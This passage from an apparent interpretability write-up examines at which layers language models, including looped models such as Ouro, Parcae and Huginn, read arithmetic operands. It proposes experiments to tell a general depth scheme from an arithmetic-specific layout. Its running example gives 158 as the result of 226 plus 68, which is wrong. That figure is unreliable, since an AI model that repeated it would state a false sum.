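This is some of the better evidence for a general scheme. It suggests that the fixed depth comes from pretraining on general text, since a model that learns only mathematics can adapt its depth to the problem. The small models also used more of their layers for the answer when training didn't require them to predict the question. Learning to predict every next word may therefore take up layers a model could otherwise use for calculation. Four problems are too few to settle this, and the models differ greatly in size.

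### When a model runs through its layers several times

Looped models run the same block of layers several times before they answer, so each loop reaches the middle of the block at a different distance from the input. This makes it possible to distinguish the effect of relative depth from that of distance to the input.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four looped models, mostly on 256 school word problems. In three of them, the pattern of broad and narrow attention repeated in every loop and resembled that of a comparable ordinary model. A looped version of Llama had inherited its stages from the ordinary model it was built from, but the other two, Ouro and Parcae, developed theirs while training as looped models. The stages therefore don't depend simply on how many layers the model has already run.

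Architecture does affect these stages. Huginn, the fourth model, didn't resemble any known ordinary model. It rescales the residual stream at every layer, which probably prevents the oversized marker vector from forming. Parcae's pattern differed from that of older language models but matched that of a Parcae version that ran its layers only once. Ouro's stages also drifted when it ran more loops than in training.

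Blayney and colleagues also point out that Llama models can mix information heavily in their middle layers. The operands arrive halfway through Llama-3-8B, which fits this observation better than the claim that mixing stops after the first fifth of the layers. However, they averaged their measurements over heads and tokens and didn't follow individual operands. We don't know whether a looped model fetches 226 and 68 once or in the middle of every loop.

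### How to tell a general scheme from a special layout

The existing studies mostly compare one task in one model with another task in another model. A better comparison would apply the same method to several tasks in several models. Yan's overwriting test would suit this because it shows the layer after which the final token no longer depends on the other tokens.

The tasks should all require the model to combine information at the final token. Sums, the greater-than sentences and questions about months are good candidates. One would also measure each model's general boundary on ordinary text, for instance the layer where attention's contribution drops.

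If the placements follow a general scheme, the tasks should switch at nearly the same layer within each model, and that layer should move with the general boundary from one model to the next. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the general boundary should lie near 0.67 rather than 0.50. If the layout is specific to arithmetic, sums could switch at one depth and the other tasks at another, with no relation to the general boundary.

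An easier experiment could test why the final token in Llama-3-8B reads the operands so late. It would freeze the states at "226" and "68" after an early layer, as Hochman and colleagues did with names, and leave the rest of the model running. If the model still produced 158 with the operands frozen after layer 4, they would have been ready about ten layers before the final token read them, so preparing them could not explain the delay. Mamidanna and colleagues showed that the raw embeddings aren't enough, so the operands need some preparation, but we don't know how many layers it takes.

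Testing whether the middle position is necessary would require intervening in training. One could train two small language models on the same text, but let the second model's final token read the operands of a sum only in the first quarter of the layers. If this restricted model learned to add equally well and its MLPs began calculating earlier, the middle position would be a normal result of training but not necessary. If it added much worse despite having more layers left for the calculation, early layers would seem unsuited to fetching operands.
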